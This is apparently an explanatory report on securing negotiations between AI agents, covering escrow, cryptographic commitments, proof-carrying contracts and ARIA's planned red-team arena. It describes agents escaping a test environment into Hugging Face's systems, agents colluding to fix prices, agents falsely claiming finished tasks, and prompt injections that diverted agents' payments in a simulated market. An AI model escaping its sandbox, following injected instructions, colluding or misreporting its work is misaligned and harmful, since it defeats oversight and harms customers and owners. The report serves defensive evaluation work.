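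*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that A2A has no rules about the quality of the deals it carries, although over 150 organizations have adopted it, and proposes adding a verification layer on top. Such a layer could check, for example, that a deal is individually rational, meaning that it leaves no party worse off than having no deal. Companies that use negotiating agents for procurement typically surround them with approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) left these out of its 9,840 test negotiations to study the models alone.

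The security reasoner has three parts. A protocol designer describes the deal as if an honest middleman would carry it out, a cryptography solver replaces the middleman with cryptographic techniques, and an implementer writes the code. Suppose the code refunds the laboratory unless its agent confirms by Friday evening that the sensors passed. The laboratory can keep both the sensors and the money by not confirming, although nobody agreed to that. ARIA grades reasoners from level 1, an assistant that advises a person, to level 4, a researcher that discovers new cryptographic techniques. Level 2, an orchestrator that combines known protocols such as a well-tested escrow template, is enough for this purchase.

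At the last stage, the agent might see the carrier's scan of one parcel and report that 20 working sensors have arrived. A language model can write a convincing statement about something that didn't happen, so each claim in the agent's report needs a link to the signed record that supports it. A court may require more evidence. *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that contracts are enforceable only with evidence of a breach, and that data logs and a model's own explanations are unlikely to meet legal standards of proof.

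### Escrow and sealed bids

With escrow, a third party holds the £400 until the supplier has met an agreed condition. This assures the supplier that the money exists and the laboratory that the supplier can't take it without meeting the condition. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a version in which the third party is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases the payment automatically. The parties then have to trust the code and the blockchain instead of each other. A smart contract suits a job such as a calculation, where a program can check a proof that the work is complete.

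Escrow ties up money and usually costs a fee. Many blockchains charge users for computation in units called gas. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents governed by smart contracts, estimates that registering one agent takes 85,000 to 100,000 units. If a unit cost ten billionths of an ether and an ether cost £2,000, registration would cost up to £2. If gas cost ten times as much at a busy time, registration would cost up to £20, or 5% of the sensor order.

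The laboratory might also want several suppliers to bid without seeing one another's prices. Each supplier can make a commitment, which means publishing a fingerprint of its bid first and revealing the bid later. The fingerprints below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Supplier | Secret bid | Secret random number | Fingerprint published before noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £410 | 7316 | c04e |
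| B | £395 | 2281 | 91ab |
| C | £400 | 5507 | 3f7d |

Each supplier hashes its bid together with its random number. After noon, all three publish their bids and random numbers, so anyone can recompute the fingerprints. B wins at £395. If B sees C's £400 and tries to raise its bid to £399, the new fingerprint will not match 91ab, and with a good hash function B cannot find another random number that makes it match. As in a hashed log, the random number keeps others from guessing the price.

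Commitments take little computation, but they can't force anyone to open a bid. B could enter once at £380 and again under another name at £395, wait for its rivals to open theirs, and then open only the £395 bid. That would earn it £15 more than the lower bid. A £20 deposit, forfeited for each unopened bid, would turn the gain into a £5 loss. To set the deposit, the laboratory has to guess how much a bidder could gain by waiting.

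### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Two agents could agree on a price without telling each other their limits by sending those limits to a program in a protected area of a processor. Attestation would let both sides check which program was running. Suppose the laboratory will pay up to £500, the supplier will accept £380 or more, and the program splits the difference. The program returns a price of £440 and deletes its copies of the limits.

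The laboratory can still work out the supplier's minimum, because 2 × £440 − £500 = £380. Better hardware would not prevent this, because the laboratory calculates the minimum from the result that both sides asked for. The rule also rewards lying. If the laboratory had entered £420 as its limit, the price would have been £400 instead of £440. A program that picked a random price between the two limits would reveal less, but it would still reward a buyer who understated its limit.

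A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A test house might sign a calibration record covering many customers' sensors. The supplier could then prove that the record shows its 20 sensors within 0.1°C of the true temperature, without disclosing anything about the other customers. The laboratory doesn't have to trust a chip maker. However, producing such a proof generally takes far more computation than reading the record, and someone has to translate the claim into exact mathematics.

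ARIA judges that secure hardware is already practical but gives weaker guarantees than advanced cryptography, which is still impractical for many applications. It suggests using hardware for low-stakes deals, and cryptography for high-stakes deals that need little computation or whose parties can bear the cost. For a £400 order, an ordinary escrow service would probably be cheaper than either.

### Did the sensors arrive, and do they work?

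None of these methods can verify what is in the parcel. An escrow program has to rely on someone's report, and who can cheat depends on whose report it uses. If the carrier's delivery scan releases the money, the supplier can send a box of gravel and still be paid. If the laboratory's approval releases it, the laboratory can reject good sensors and demand a refund.

The two sides could split the payment, with £200 due on delivery and £200 after a seven-day test, and name an arbitrator for disputes. The supplier then gains at most £200 by sending worthless goods, and the laboratory gains at most £200 by lying about the test. If the arbitrator charges £30, disputing one faulty £20 sensor costs more than the sensor is worth, so some small breaches will go unpunished.

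ARIA's research strand on this problem covers the authenticity of sensor readings and proof that a manufacturing process took place as claimed. One existing technique is the physically unclonable function, which uses tiny variations between chips as a fingerprint. If the manufacturer records how each chip responds to a set of test signals, the laboratory can check that it received those chips and not copies. The laboratory would still need someone to test the sensors' accuracy, for example by checking that they read 0°C in ice water.

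### Proof before action

Escrow compensates the laboratory after a breach, whereas Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, try to prevent one. Their agent runs in a sandbox called the Airlock. Before using a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract whatever response comes back from outside the sandbox. The Airlock works out the statement to prove, checks the proof and only then performs the action. The untrusted agent does the potentially hard work of finding the proof, which the Airlock can then check easily.

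The main example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and get a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. In an illustrative session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The hotel then gets a 5, and asking again returns the same recorded rating. Later, the agent receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport elsewhere. The Airlock blocks this too, although it cannot recognise malicious emails. Once the agent proves that the bookings and visa are in place, the agency gets its €300 fee from escrow without needing the family's approval.

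A clause on total spending would also stop the laboratory's sub-agents from together spending more than its £500 limit, provided every payment went through the same Airlock. The framework currently covers one agent under one contract.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold for any agent, including a malicious one, and have released proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The guarantee depends on the Airlock's software and on accurate descriptions of the tools. If a hotel can charge more than the booking tool's description allows, the family may pay over €2,000. The hotel ratings come from an AI model with a fixed prompt and are treated as correct, so a hotel could still qualify because of flattering photographs. The contract also allows the agent to choose a commission-paying hotel rated 7 over a cheaper one rated 9.

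### Agents that write their own contracts

Agents may need contracts even when their models seem well behaved. In *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, recent models consistently defected in one-off social dilemmas, where each party does better by not cooperating. Binding agreements can in theory solve this. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studied learning agents that could agree to transfer rewards under set conditions. It proved that, with a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (a set of strategies that no agent would want to abandon at any point) gives the best total outcome for the group. The proof assumes that the agents can observe everything relevant, so it doesn't cover a laboratory that buys sensors without seeing them first.

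Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa examined whether language-model agents could produce contracts themselves, in one of the short projects that ARIA funded between December 2025 and February 2026. The agents negotiated terms, wrote them as a program and deployed it on a blockchain as a smart contract. In an interview, ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro says that the contracts were useful and that such enforcement systems "cannot be undermined". He gives no success rates, costs or test details, so the interview is evidence that the process can work, but not of how often it does. The claim about enforcement is too strong, because a blockchain would carry out the laboratory's silent refund as reliably as any other instruction.

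*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) presents CT-Bench, a benchmark in which self-interested agents bargain using contracts that range from natural language to formal notation. Agents based on models of various sizes performed poorly in asymmetric settings. Buying sensors from a stranger is also asymmetric, since the supplier knows more about them than the buyer does, but the asymmetries in the benchmark may be different.

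*Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026), from the Basis Research Institute, lets agents examine an agreement before they accept it. It extends choreographic programming, in which a single program describes a whole exchange and software derives each party's part from it. Every message then has a matching recipient, so the parties can't get stuck waiting for each other. Pact adds each party's choices, what each party values, and uncertain facts about the world, such as the quality of the goods, which turns the program into a game that an agent can analyse.

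The sensor purchase shows why that is useful. Suppose the sensors cost the supplier £300. If the laboratory pays first, the supplier makes £100 by shipping them and £400 by sending nothing. With escrow, it makes £100 by shipping and nothing otherwise. Ignoring reputation, the supplier has a reason to ship only if the payment is in escrow, and the laboratory's agent can work this out before it signs.

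Gopinathan and colleagues tested their solver on a simulated sale in which the bookseller knows a book's quality and the buyer sees only the price. A naive buyer treated a high price as a sign of quality, so the seller charged high prices for good and bad books alike. As the buyer reasoned more deeply about the seller, it trusted the price less. This result reproduces part of the "market for lemons", a classic economic account of how hidden quality damages trade. Gopinathan and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they have yet to prove that Pact translates programs into games correctly. Even if the analysis were correct, its usefulness would depend on how accurately the laboratory had guessed what the supplier wants.

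### Agora and protocols written on demand

Marro's work on contracts grew out of an earlier attempt to make communication between agents cheaper. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) introduced Agora, in which agents use natural language for rare requests and ordinary code for frequent ones. Two agents that keep repeating an exchange can agree on a plain-text protocol document, and each can write a routine that follows it. The document's hash serves as its name, so no central body has to number protocols, and other agents can reuse the document.

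In the first demonstration, a tour company's agent repeatedly asked a weather agent for forecasts. A natural-language exchange cost $0.020 on average. Agreeing on a protocol and writing the code cost $0.043, about as much as 2.2 of those exchanges, so the agents saved money from the third request onward. A laboratory that buys sensors once a year would gain little from setting up a protocol.

The second demonstration had 85 assistant agents and 15 agents offering services such as taxis and food delivery, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Answering 1,000 queries cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with natural language alone. A restaurant's agent learned to call a delivery agent, which checked the roads with a traffic agent, although no agent knew the whole chain. However, the researchers had given the agents one another's addresses and set up the links between them. No agent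 had the job of attacking the others, so the test measured cost and flexibility but not security.

### Would negotiated protocols make standards unnecessary?

Agents that can write a protocol whenever they need one still need some fixed rules to begin negotiating. *Agentic Bus*, a current software project, takes the view that such agents have little need for fixed standards that committees spend years developing. An agent states what it wants in natural language, and the parties negotiate a temporary interface. But the project itself implements the Liquid Interfaces Protocol and has a conventional programming interface. Agora also has fixed rules. Its messages travel over HTTPS, the web's secure transport, in the JSON data format, and contain the protocol's hash, the request and a list of places to download the protocol document.

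Agents also need to know whom they are negotiating with and how to pay. IETF's *PACT* (2026), an Internet-Draft on settlement between agents that is unrelated to Basis's language, lists what its users must obtain elsewhere, including identity, delegated authority, discovery, a payment system and a forum for disputes. Two agents cannot create most of these by talking to each other. If the supplier's agent invents its own identity scheme, the laboratory has no reason to trust the identities in it, and a forum for disputes is useful only if the losing side has to accept the result.

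Judging whether a new protocol is safe is harder still. A matching hash shows that both agents have the same document, but the document might require buyers to include their spending limit "for faster quotes". Two routines written from the same text can also disagree. If one treats the price as including 20% VAT and the other does not, the laboratory expects to pay £400 and gets a bill for £480. Agora also returns to natural language when a routine fails, so an attacker could cause a failure on purpose to attempt prompt injection. Agents could refuse to switch to natural language when money is involved.

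A person could review each new protocol, but the second Agora demonstration saved only $28.56 in total, less than the £30 cost of an hour of a technician's time. Widely used standards spread the cost of review across all their users, and people have had longer to find faults in them. *Agora* itself expects frequent exchanges to use established protocols where these exist, and encourages programmers to supply tested implementations.

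The argument for negotiated protocols is strongest for the contents of messages. If two agents can agree for a few pence on which fields belong in a quote for temperature sensors, no committee needs to decide. The argument is weak for identity, payment and basic security, where a private agreement between two agents is of little use to anyone else. Negotiated protocols could therefore reduce the number of standards needed, while making the remaining ones more important.

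### When the agreement is against everyone else

ARIA worries that agents will form cartels against people, and the tools in this section could also help them do so. Suppose two suppliers can each provide the sensors at a cost of £300. If both charge £400 and share the orders equally, each makes £50 per order on average. A supplier that drops its price to £390 wins the order and makes £90. The incentive to undercut makes cartels unstable, and the members cannot ask a court to enforce a price-fixing agreement.

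A smart contract could still enforce an agreement between the suppliers to charge at least £400. Each supplier would deposit £100 per order, which its rival could claim by producing a signed quote from that supplier below £400. A supplier that undercut the price would then gain £90 but lose £100. The rival could get the quote by posing as a customer, and the supplier couldn't deny it because of the same signature that protects honest buyers. The theorem about contracts and the best total outcome doesn't protect the laboratory, because the total covers only the agents in the game and the laboratory isn't one of them.

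Collusion is also hard to stop if nobody controls the agents. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes agents that use blockchains and secure hardware to hold their own cryptocurrency keys and act with less human intervention. A regulator that wanted to recover the suppliers' deposits might find no company able to hand them over. Requiring every agent that can lock up money to have an identifiable principal would help, but only where payment services and other agents enforced the rule.

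For ordinary commercial agents, the separate component that holds the signing key could refuse to sign any contract that the agent's owner can't read, and keep a copy of each signed contract for auditors. This works against an agent that colludes without its owner's knowledge. It does little when the owners want to form a cartel, so competition authorities would need access to the records too. They could also reward the first member to hand over the contract, as they already do with human cartels.

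Limiting agents to approved protocols would make secret enforcement harder, but it would also rule out the custom protocols that ARIA hopes to make possible. Two sellers could still use the last digits of their public prices to tell each other when to raise prices, and each message would look like a normal quote. Authorities would have to look for unusual patterns in the prices, but these patterns may also have innocent causes, such as a shared rise in costs.

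ARIA plans to release work openly by default after 60 days, subject to safety limits. It also plans to embargo newly found vulnerabilities and reward red teams. These measures are better suited to finding faults in the tools than to preventing their misuse, since sellers could use fault-free software to run a price-fixing contract. ARIA's arena could test for collusion directly by including customers outside the deal and deducting points for their losses. Otherwise, two sellers' agents that fixed a price and kept the agreement secret could score well on both completing their task and protecting their data.

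## How a shared adversarial arena works

Developers who test their own security tools often choose the attacks too, as Nguyen and Husain did with ATI. In a shared arena, people who gain from breaking the tools choose the attacks. Agents from different teams interact there, some as attackers, and the organisers score the results. The Scaling Trust Arena has not opened yet, but ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), a March tender for a partner to build and run it, contains a fairly detailed design.

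In the tender, ARIA set aside about £10m to build and run the arena over three years. It also planned £250,000 in prizes each quarter, split among the active challenges, and a £1m grand prize for every season. ARIA called the quarterly figure tentative and has since changed the timetable and the form of the arena.

### Benchmarks and challenges

ARIA plans two kinds of test, benchmarks and challenges. A benchmark tests a single agent, or part of one, on a specific skill, with no other agents present. Anyone can download it, run it on their own computer and report the score. A challenge is a live session between several agents, each with a task and a security policy that sets the rules it must follow while doing the task.

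The laboratory might use a benchmark to check whether its purchasing agent can read the total price correctly from 100 quotations. Every agent gets the same quotations, so the scores are easy to compare, but developers can also train their agents on those quotations. A team that reports its own score can run the benchmark ten times and submit the best result. Andy Zou (2025) argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that static tests create a false sense of security because their attacks do not adapt to the agent.

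Attackers in a challenge can adapt, which makes scores harder to compare over time. If the laboratory's agent protects its data in 98% of sessions in one quarter and 90% in the next, the agent may have got worse or the attackers may have got better. ARIA intends to enter its own baseline agent and baseline red team. If it kept a version of each unchanged, every quarter's entrants could face the same opponents in at least part of the test.

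### One challenge, step by step

Suppose the arena turned the sensor purchase into a challenge. ARIA gives a similar example, in which two agents must reach a mutually beneficial agreement within a strict limit on time or tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The session would start with these instructions:

| | Task | Security policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent | Buy 20 sensors accurate to 0.1°C for at most £487 | Never reveal the limit or the project |
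| Seller's agent | Sell 20 sensors for at least £362 | Never reveal the minimum or the names of other customers |

The arena's engine, the software that hosts the session, would show each agent only its own row. The agents would connect to the engine over the internet and start negotiating, while the engine recorded every message in a transcript.

In some sessions, a red team's agent would play the seller. Its only goal is to make the buyer's agent break its security policy. It might offer a very low price to any buyer who fills in a box marked "approved budget", or hide a prompt injection in the delivery terms. Because it earns nothing for selling sensors, it can promise terms that would bankrupt a real business, which makes it more dangerous than an ordinary seller in that respect.

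Afterwards, each agent reports what it did, and the arena scores it. The task is fairly easy to check, because the arena only has to look in the transcript for an agreement for 20 suitable sensors at £487 or less. Leaks are harder to detect. A program can search the transcript for "487", but it would miss "I could stretch to just under £490". The arena could instead ask the red team to name the limit and count a close answer as a leak, but a red team that had learned nothing could still guess correctly. If limits were always multiples of £50 between £300 and £700, it would be right one time in nine, so the arena should draw less predictable limits and change them for every session.

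Human judges can recognise indirect leaks, but their time is limited. Experts from the British and American government AI institutes judged Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a month-long public competition to attack AI agents. The organisers kept the models anonymous, which made it harder for contestants to look up known weaknesses, and added new targets every week. Gray Swan counted 1.8 million attempts. Reading them all at one minute each would take 30,000 hours, so an arena of that size needs software to pick out the sessions that people should examine.

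Some of ARIA's proposed challenges leave the agents to discover which technique they need. In one, agents earn points for finding the entries that their private lists have in common, and lose points if any agent learns more than that. Two laboratories might do this to find out which suppliers had cheated them both. Exchanging hashes of the suppliers' names would not be safe, because names are easy to guess. The winning strategy is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the overlap. The instructions don't mention cryptography, so an agent has to recognise that the problem calls for this method and then set it up correctly. Nicola Greco, a cryptographer who advises the programme, has built a demonstration arena with challenges like this. ARIA also offered up to £20,000 each for short exploratory projects, including prototypes of games that measure how well agents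 coordinate.

### Scoring utility and security

ARIA proposes to score agents on utility, their ability to complete the task, and security, their ability to respect their policies. It has not fixed the formulas. A simple version would use the percentage of sessions in which the agent completed the task and the percentage in which it broke no rule. Four agents might score as follows:

| Agent | Utility | Security |
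|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 98% |
| C | 55% | 90% |
| D, which never interacts | 0% | 100% |

B beats C on both measures, so nobody who cares only about these two scores should choose C. Ranking A and B requires deciding how much a completed task is worth compared with a breach. D never talks to anyone, which makes it useless but gives it a perfect security score, so no other agent beats it on both measures.

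A prize needs a single winner, and a small change in the scoring weights can change who wins. Suppose entrant A averages 80 and entrant B averages 79 when utility and security count equally. If utility counts for 45% and security for 55%, A gets 79.0 and B gets 80.9. A £1m grand prize could depend on the weights, so ARIA should publish them before the season starts.

Users can compare the agents more meaningfully in money. Suppose each completed purchase saves the laboratory £90 of a technician's time, and each breach costs it £100 because the supplier learns the laboratory's limit and raises the price. A is then worth 0.9 × £90 − 0.3 × £100 = £51 per session, and B is worth 0.6 × £90 − 0.02 × £100 = £52. If a breach cost only £20, A would be well ahead, at £75 against £53.60. If a breach cost more than £2,700, every agent except D would lose money on average, and the laboratory should make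 its purchases itself.

ARIA accepts that security is eventually part of usefulness, since an insecure agent becomes less useful over time, but it sees value in showing the two separately. A hospital and a laboratory could use the same published scores and sensibly pick different agents. A single combined score would impose ARIA's own weighting of security and usefulness on both.

ARIA also plans to measure the cost of completing a task and how well an agent performs across different challenges. Performance across challenges matters because an agent tuned to negotiate over sensors might fail at anything else. ARIA has told applicants that it will design the challenges to test general capabilities.

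### What a clean record proves

Suppose another agent, E, goes through 300 sessions without a breach. If the chance of a breach in each session is p, and the sessions are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest breach rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

E's developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its breach rate in sessions like these is no more than about 1%. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean sessions, so they would need about 3,000 clean sessions to lower it to 0.1%.

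A 1% breach rate is still high for an agent that works all day, because over 100 purchases it would give a 63% chance of at least one breach. The bound also fails if the laboratory picks E because it tops a leaderboard. If 100 agents each had a true breach rate of 1%, about five of them would get through 300 sessions without a breach by luck alone and tie for first place. The organisers could correct for this by retesting the leaders in new sessions and counting only those results.

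It is also hard to make the tests independent. If one red team sends the same prompt injection 300 times, E has in effect passed one test many times. ARIA says it may repeat challenges to obtain statistical significance, but repetition helps only if the attacks, the opponents and the private data vary enough.

The 95% bound holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, and criminals have no reason to draw theirs at random. Suppose that exactly one of 500 phrasings of a request makes E reveal its limit, and that it works every time. A tester who picks phrasings at random will see a breach in 0.2% of sessions on average, and has a 55% chance of seeing none in 300. An adaptive attacker who tries the phrasings one after another will find the right one within 500 attempts and can then use it on every purchase. E's breach rate rises from 0.2% to 100%, although E has not changed.

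Reporting how hard people tried would be more informative. A statement such as "Twelve red teams made 40,000 attempts over three months, with £50,000 on offer, and none succeeded" gives a buyer some idea of how much time and money an attack might take, though not the probability that one would succeed. It is better evidence for an agent that guards a £487 spending limit than for one that guards £5m, since nobody in the arena had £5m to gain. It also goes out of date as attackers get better models.

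### Modular parts and no required protocol

ARIA wants the arena to consist of thin, modular parts, so that outsiders can propose a challenge and plug it in. Its starting position is that all new code should carry an open-source licence, either MIT or Apache 2. It also wants anyone to be able to export the results under a permissive licence, eventually including the transcripts. A university could then run its own copy of the arena with a challenge about medical records, or recalculate ARIA's scores using different weights.

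ARIA does not intend to require a particular agent architecture or a single communication protocol. This makes sense while so many protocols are unsettled. An arena that required A2A would give that protocol an advantage before anyone had compared how it and the alternatives perform under attack. It would also exclude agents that write their own protocols, which ARIA hopes to see.

Letting agents use different protocols makes results harder to interpret. If an agent that uses A2A completes 90% of its purchases and one that uses plain English completes 60%, the difference may be due to the protocol, the model, the instructions or the amount of computing power. Two good agents with no protocol in common might also fail to make a deal and both get a low utility score. To measure the effect of a protocol, the organisers would have to run the same pair of agents many times and change only the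 protocol. ARIA has kept the option of limiting the computing power or the types of model in a challenge, which would remove two of the other explanations.

An arena sets some standards even if it requires no protocol. Every entrant has to connect through the arena's interfaces, which may include MCP endpoints, and read tasks and policies in its formats. If thousands of developers write software for those formats, they may keep using them elsewhere. The format of the transcripts would matter most to researchers, because a thousand transcripts in 20 formats would be hard to analyse together, even if they were all open. ARIA told applicants that it had not yet defined a schema for the traces behind agents' reports, and might need several approaches. A minimal common record of who sent what, when, and under which policy would make results much easier to compare without restricting how the agents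 talk.

### From a digital launch to a physical economy

ARIA originally planned to build prototypes in May and June 2026, test a first public version from July to September and launch the full arena in October. The arena would be digital at first, then add simulations of the physical world, and later include robots and trusted sensors where they made the tests materially better.

The arena is now due to go live in early 2027 at a physical site in the UK. ARIA describes a small economy in which AI agents run autonomous organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and red teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA has released an initial specification and is collecting comments on it through its Discord server, so the rules in the March tender may change further.

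ARIA had sought one partner but ended up with three: Andon Labs, BT6 and the engineering firm Amodo Design. Andon Labs already runs Vending-Bench Arena, which tests how agents bargain, coordinate and collude in a shared economic environment. BT6 calls itself "an elite AI hacker collective" in *Frontier AI Red Team*. Hiring hackers to help build the arena should expose weaknesses early, but people who know its weak points should not also compete for the red-team prizes.

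The new plan resembles "autonomous business", one of the tender's open-ended challenges, in which an agent works with suppliers, manufacturers and customers to sell a product at a profit. Profit is an attractive score because it needs no weights. An organisation that pays a fake invoice loses money, so its poor security lowers its score automatically. However, profit does not capture harm to others. If an organisation leaks its customers' addresses, the customers suffer most of the harm. A cartel would also score well. The arena would therefore still need a separate security score and deductions for customers' losses.

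A physical economy also produces less data. If one trial of a business takes a week, 300 trials in a row would take almost six years. Running 300 businesses at once would not give 300 independent results, because a supplier that goes bankrupt hurts all its customers. The site is therefore likely to be better at revealing new kinds of failure than at measuring how often they happen. Once a red team has found a weakness there, the organisers could reproduce it in a cheap digital challenge and run that thousands of times. ARIA has also said it wants to offer a realistic simulation that people can use anywhere in the world. Without one, small teams far from the UK would be at a disadvantage.

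### Threats to the arena itself

People will be invited to cheat each other in the arena, but some will try to cheat the arena itself. ARIA asks its partner to prepare for fake entrants, theft of other teams' strategies or code, agents that break out of their sandboxes, and attacks that overload the system.

Fake entrants can raise a team's score, much as fake customers raise a seller's reputation. Suppose a team's agent completes 60% of its tasks with 40 honest opponents, and the team then enters 20 fake opponents that accept any offer. If the arena chooses opponents at random, the agent's average rises to (40 × 60% + 20 × 100%) / 60, or about 73%. A team can also enter 100 copies of one agent, which gives it 100 chances to get a clean record by luck. ARIA could require each team to prove its identity and never match two agents with the same owner, but every extra check makes it harder for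 newcomers to join, and ARIA wants to keep the barrier to entry low.

ARIA does not want to host the agents, although it may offer credits for outside hosting. Teams can then keep their code on their own computers, where the arena cannot leak it, but the arena's operators cannot see what is running there. A team could secretly replace its agent halfway through a season or have a skilled person type the replies. Attestation would help against a replaced agent, but less against a person typing unless it covered everything that could send a message on the agent's behalf.

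Rivals can also learn from transcripts. If the transcripts show that B always makes its final offer after exactly six messages, the next seller can wait for it. ARIA does not expect teams to publish their work while they are competing, but it will ask them to do so afterwards, including model weights and training data where relevant. The delay protects teams that developed something new, although earlier publication would help researchers and latecomers.

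Participants can game the score without a break-in. An agent could falsely claim to have finished a task, so the arena has to check each report against the transcript. A red team could go easy on a friend's agent. If red teams can win part of the £1m grand prize, one that finds a serious weakness in January might also save it for the end of the season. With five active challenges, each would have £50,000 in quarterly prizes, which gives teams some reason to reveal attacks earlier. ARIA could strengthen that incentive by giving most of the reward to whoever reports a weakness first.

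### Containing the agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of their test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, a commentary on the incident, attributes it to agents exploring the gap between what their designers intended and what the test rewarded, which does not require hostile aims.

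ARIA's arena will deliberately reward attacks, so it needs boundaries that hold even when agents misbehave. A sandbox normally restricts which files a program can open and which addresses it can contact. But if the agents run on their teams' own computers, the arena can control only what passes through its own systems. A red team's agent with an ordinary internet connection could attack a rival's server directly, with only the competition rules and the law to deter the team. For the most dangerous challenges, the organisers would have to run the agents themselves or require an approved host, even though ARIA would prefer not to be a hosting platform.

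Selling real products makes complete isolation impossible. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, classify agent economies by whether they emerged on their own or by design, and by how permeable, or open to the human economy, they are. ARIA's site would be designed but permeable, since customers' money comes in and products go out. The organisers could still limit its contact with the outside world. A bank could cap each organisation's payments, a fixed list could limit which outside suppliers the agents can contact, and staff could have a switch to cut the machines' power. Customers would also need to know that they were buying from an experiment, because unlike the competing teams they have not agreed to be attacked.

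ARIA is open to sharing liability with its partner if something goes wrong, or to a safe harbour that protects the partner when a contestant acts maliciously within the intended scope of a challenge. It warns that this may not be possible in all cases. Such an arrangement would do little for an outside company whose systems an agent damaged, so the organisers would need insurance or a compensation fund for third parties.

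### Oversight, disclosure and computing power

ARIA's plans for oversight seem to have weakened between February and March 2026. In its February thesis, ARIA proposed a Challenge Oversight Board, with members from academia, industry and civil society, to adjudicate changes to the rules. In the March tender, it planned a Safety Oversight Committee that could give independent opinions on rule changes, the disclosure of vulnerabilities, and challenges that might teach agents dangerous skills. Unlike the board, the committee may only be able to object to a rule change, not stop it. ARIA keeps responsibility for selecting the challenges and governing the programme. The board and the committee may be the same body under different names, in which case ARIA should settle that body's powers before the arena opens.

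Independent oversight matters because ARIA funds some of the tools that will compete in the arena, which gives it an interest in the results. ARIA argues that it can provide neutral testing grounds in a way that no AI laboratory or for-profit company could, which is plausible as far as commercial rivalry goes. But it has also told applicants that use and performance in the arena will show that their tools are feasible. If those tools do badly, ARIA will have to choose between changing the tools and changing the challenges. Giving an outside body a say over the challenges would make a good result more believable.

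The plan to release work by default after 60 days should also specify when the 60 days start. If they run from each session, an attack first used on the opening day of a quarter would become public a month before the quarter ends, and every other red team could copy it. If they run from the end of the season, agents outside the arena could stay exposed for much longer without their owners knowing about the weakness. ARIA's planned embargoes on vulnerabilities could solve part of this problem. The organisers could tell the maker of the affected software immediately and keep the transcript private until a fix is available. The embargo should have a final date, because otherwise a company that is slow to fix its software could delay publication indefinitely.

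A physical site also raises privacy questions, because cameras and sensors used to check what a robot did may record the people around it. ARIA plans to ban uses that could lead to surveillance, forbid biometric inferences in the arena, and formally account for the privacy loss from any use of human data.

Smaller teams will also need help with computing costs. An agent that writes 20 possible replies and checks each one for leaks before sending the best will probably be safer than one that sends its first attempt, but it may cost 20 times as much to run. ARIA intends to provide baseline computing credits, hardware kits and grants so that smaller teams can compete, but in the tender it explicitly ruled out guaranteeing fairness across hardware or computing power. Credits will let more people enter, but a rich team can still score higher by spending more. Separate rankings for agents that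 cost less than, say, 10p, £1 and £10 per session would show how much of the winner's advantage came from its design. They would also be more useful than a single ranking to a laboratory that spends £400 at a time.

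## What tests of interacting agents have found

ARIA's arena has not opened yet, but other groups have let agents trade, compete and face attackers, and several of their findings are relevant to the laboratory's £400 order. The agents generally had no signed credentials or escrow, so they had to judge strangers mostly by what the strangers told them.

### A simulated market

Microsoft's simulated market comes closest to the sensor purchase. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave up to 100 invented customers an agent each. These agents searched among up to 300 invented restaurants or contractors, questioned the businesses' agents, and paid for an order. Each customer's agent tried to maximise

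utility = V × F − P,

where P is the price paid, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and V is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating. Paying $10 at a suitable restaurant gives $22 − $10 = $12. Paying $10 at one without outdoor seating gives −$10.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility for all customers. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 lowered total utility by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

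The agents also strongly preferred whichever offer arrived first, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage over later offers at 10 to 30 times, though in the mildest case they describe it was 4.5 times (60% for the first offer against 13.3% for the third). Taking the first offer harms a customer only when a better one is on its way, and the researchers suspect that this partly explains why longer lists led to worse purchases. A supplier could therefore gain more from a faster server than from better sensors. The laboratory could fix this with a few lines of ordinary code that stop its agent from accepting anything before a deadline.

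In another experiment, some businesses' descriptions contained invented awards, made-up reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these. Prompt injections often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, and the last two, which are smaller models, were also swayed by the fake awards and reviews. Agents in the market had five actions, including searching, sending messages and paying, but no way to check a certificate. With signed credentials, software could have rejected the invented awards whichever model was reading them. Signatures would not have let it reject the scare stories, because a missing signature doesn't show that a rumour is false.

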